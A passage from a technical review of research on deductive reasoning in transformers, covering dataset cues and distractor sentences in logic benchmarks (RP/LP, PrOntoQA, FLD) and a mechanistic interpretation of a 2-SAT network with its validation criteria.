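Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, tried to weaken these remaining cues. They changed a few rules or facts in a problem to reverse its label, then made other changes to keep its simple statistics nearly the same. Adding the modified problems to RP data lowered the label's correlation with the number of rules from 0.277 to 0.019, and its correlation with the number of times the query occurs from 0.431 to 0.078. The first drop is partly due to opposite correlations cancelling out, since the correlation is −0.247 among the modified problems alone. A network that could tell modified problems from original ones could therefore still use the number of rules to predict the label. Vompa and Tammet also acknowledge that more complex cues may remain.

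They also found that the usual way of balancing depth leaves a cue to the answer. If the generator balances unprovable problems by the depth of a backward search from the query, forward chaining tends to stop early on them, so a long forward chain suggests that the query is provable. They balanced the depth of forward chaining instead.

They trained eight-layer transformers on RP problems and tested them on LP. Training a network to write out derivations as well as answer directly raised the accuracy of its direct answers by an average of 19 percentage points on problems no deeper than those in training. The modified problems added 7 points when combined with this training but gave no measurable benefit without it. With 128 layers, direct answers became about as accurate as written derivations up to depth 6 but remained less accurate on deeper problems. Poor transfer from RP to LP is therefore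 not inevitable, although these networks had more help than BERT, including worked derivations and tags marking each word's logical role.

Large language models have also overtaken the 2022 results. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M et al., 2025) tested models on SimpleLogic problems up to depth 11, with ordinary words in one test set and random strings in another. GPT-5 scored 100 percent on both without any training on the task. Statistical cues like those in SimpleLogic could not produce this score, because they almost always fail on some problems. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93 percent with ordinary words but only 65 percent with random strings, although the logic was of the same kind. A BERT model trained on 40,000 examples up to depth 7 scored 71 and 61 percent. The original finding therefore still describes small networks trained only on labels, but it does not limit what language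 models can do.

### Distractor sentences

Adding an irrelevant sentence to a written problem can remove a cue, much as distractor clauses do in assignment data. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a set of problems about chains of categories. Many use invented words, so a model cannot rely on facts about real animals. A typical problem might be to decide whether Max is cold, given that every wumpus is a dumpus, every dumpus is cold, and Max is a wumpus.

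Without distractors, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, predicted the labels almost perfectly. A model can do this without following Max's chain, because only one sentence about a category mentions coldness, and that category is always on the chain. Max is cold if that sentence contains "is cold" and not cold if it contains "is not cold".

To counter this heuristic, Saparov and He insert a sentence at a random position that gives a new category the opposite property, such as "Every yumpus is not cold". The property and its opposite now each occur once, so a model can no longer answer just by finding the word. But the new category isn't connected to the chain, so "yumpus" occurs in only one sentence, while "dumpus" occurs in at least two. A model could still find the answer by choosing the sentence whose category appears elsewhere.

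Checking the written reasoning also guards against guessing. Saparov and He translated each sentence of a model's reasoning into logic and checked whether it followed from earlier ones. When five-step problems used invented words and gave the sentences in the less helpful order, about 55 percent of InstructGPT's proofs were valid. The first error was usually a valid step that led away from the answer.

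The FLD corpus, which Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, generated from the basic rules of first-order logic, mixes three kinds of distractors:

- Logical distractors resemble a real fact in form. If the proof uses $(A \wedge B) \to C$, the distractor might be $(\neg A \wedge B) \to C$.
- Linguistic distractors replace one word in a real sentence with another of the same grammatical type.
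- Negative-tree distractors are the starting facts of a second proof, which leads to an irrelevant conclusion. A model has to look ahead to avoid following it.

Since the facts in a negative tree connect to one another, recurring terms no longer distinguish the real proof. But distractors can change the correct label. Suppose the facts are $B$ and $(A \wedge B) \to C$, so $C$ is unknown. Adding $(\neg A \wedge B) \to C$ makes $C$ provable, because $C$ then follows whether $A$ is true or false. The experimenter therefore has to recompute the label after adding distractors.

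Morishita and colleagues tested how distractors affected T5 language models that they trained to write proofs. After the main training, they also gave each model 300 examples of the type used in the test. A proof counted as correct only if the final answer was also right.

| Main training | Correct without distractors | Correct with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 76.4% | 56.7% |
| Up to about 20 distractors | 75.2% | 66.8% |

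Training with distractors improved accuracy by 10 points on problems that contained them and lowered it by about 1 point on the others. The team also tested GPT-4, then the strongest model available to them. It chose the correct answer from "proved", "disproved" and "unknown" 52 percent of the time, but only 13 percent of its responses also had a correct proof.

### The algorithm inside a 2-SAT network

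Another task is to decide whether any assignment makes a formula true. In 2-SAT, the formula is a CNF with two literals in every clause. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, trained a two-layer transformer on 2-SAT formulas with up to five variables. Every formula had ten clauses, so the network could not use the number of clauses to predict the label. They generated a million satisfiable and a million unsatisfiable formulas, removed duplicates, and used 60 percent for training. The network classified 99.76 percent of the rest correctly.

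The team then worked out the algorithm from the network's attention patterns and neurons:

1. The first layer acts as a parser. At the second literal of each clause, attention combines the two literals, so that position comes to represent the whole clause.
2. The second layer collects the clauses at the end of the input, where 34 of its 512 hidden neurons do nearly all the work. Each responds to formulas that are true on certain assignments.
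3. The output acts as an OR. Strong activity in any of the 34 neurons is enough for the answer "satisfiable".

The network therefore learned a form of exhaustive search over the 32 possible assignments. Efficient 2-SAT algorithms do not need to try every assignment, but the network had enough capacity to do so with five variables. Twenty variables would have more than a million possible assignments.

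The neurons do not correspond one-to-one with assignments. The team described their behaviour in two ways. In the simpler description, each neuron is active if the formula is true on at least one assignment from a particular list. The more detailed description uses decision trees to account for assignments that make a neuron less active.

#### Four criteria for an interpretation

Palumbo and colleagues treat an interpretation as a program with stages that match the stages of the network. One translation turns the network's activity into symbols, such as a list of clauses, and another turns symbols back into activity. The interpretation then has to meet four criteria, which they call axioms:

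- Prefix equivalence: after running from the start to any stage, the program has the same symbols as the network.
- Component equivalence: each stage of the program produces the same symbols as the network when it starts from the network's own previous state.
- Prefix replaceability: replacing all the network's stages up to a given point with the program leaves the final answer unchanged.
- Component replaceability: replacing any single stage leaves the final answer unchanged.

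The prefix tests matter because small errors in separate stages can add up. For each criterion, the team measured the share of formulas on which it fails, written $\varepsilon$, and reported the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval. For the first two stages, the prefix and component versions gave the same results:

| Stage | Different symbols | Different answer after replacement |
|---|---|---|
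| Parser | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Neurons, described by decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Neurons, described by lists of assignments | 30.9% | 0.3% |

For the final OR by itself, the error rate was 0.4 percent.

The simpler description of the neurons predicts their activity less well but reproduces the network's answers better. A program that solved 2-SAT perfectly would disagree with this network on only 0.24 percent of formulas, no matter how the network works internally. Matching an accurate network's answers is therefore weak evidence for an interpretation, and distinguishing the two descriptions requires the equivalence tests.

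The results also depend on how the team converts between neuron activity and true-or-false values. They count a neuron as active above 0.5, but when they replace the neurons with the program, they set the active ones to 2. Without this amplification, the replacement changes the answer on about 25 percent of formulas with the decision trees and 13.5 percent with the lists. A true-or-false description of each neuron therefore omits how strongly it responds, which affects the network's output.
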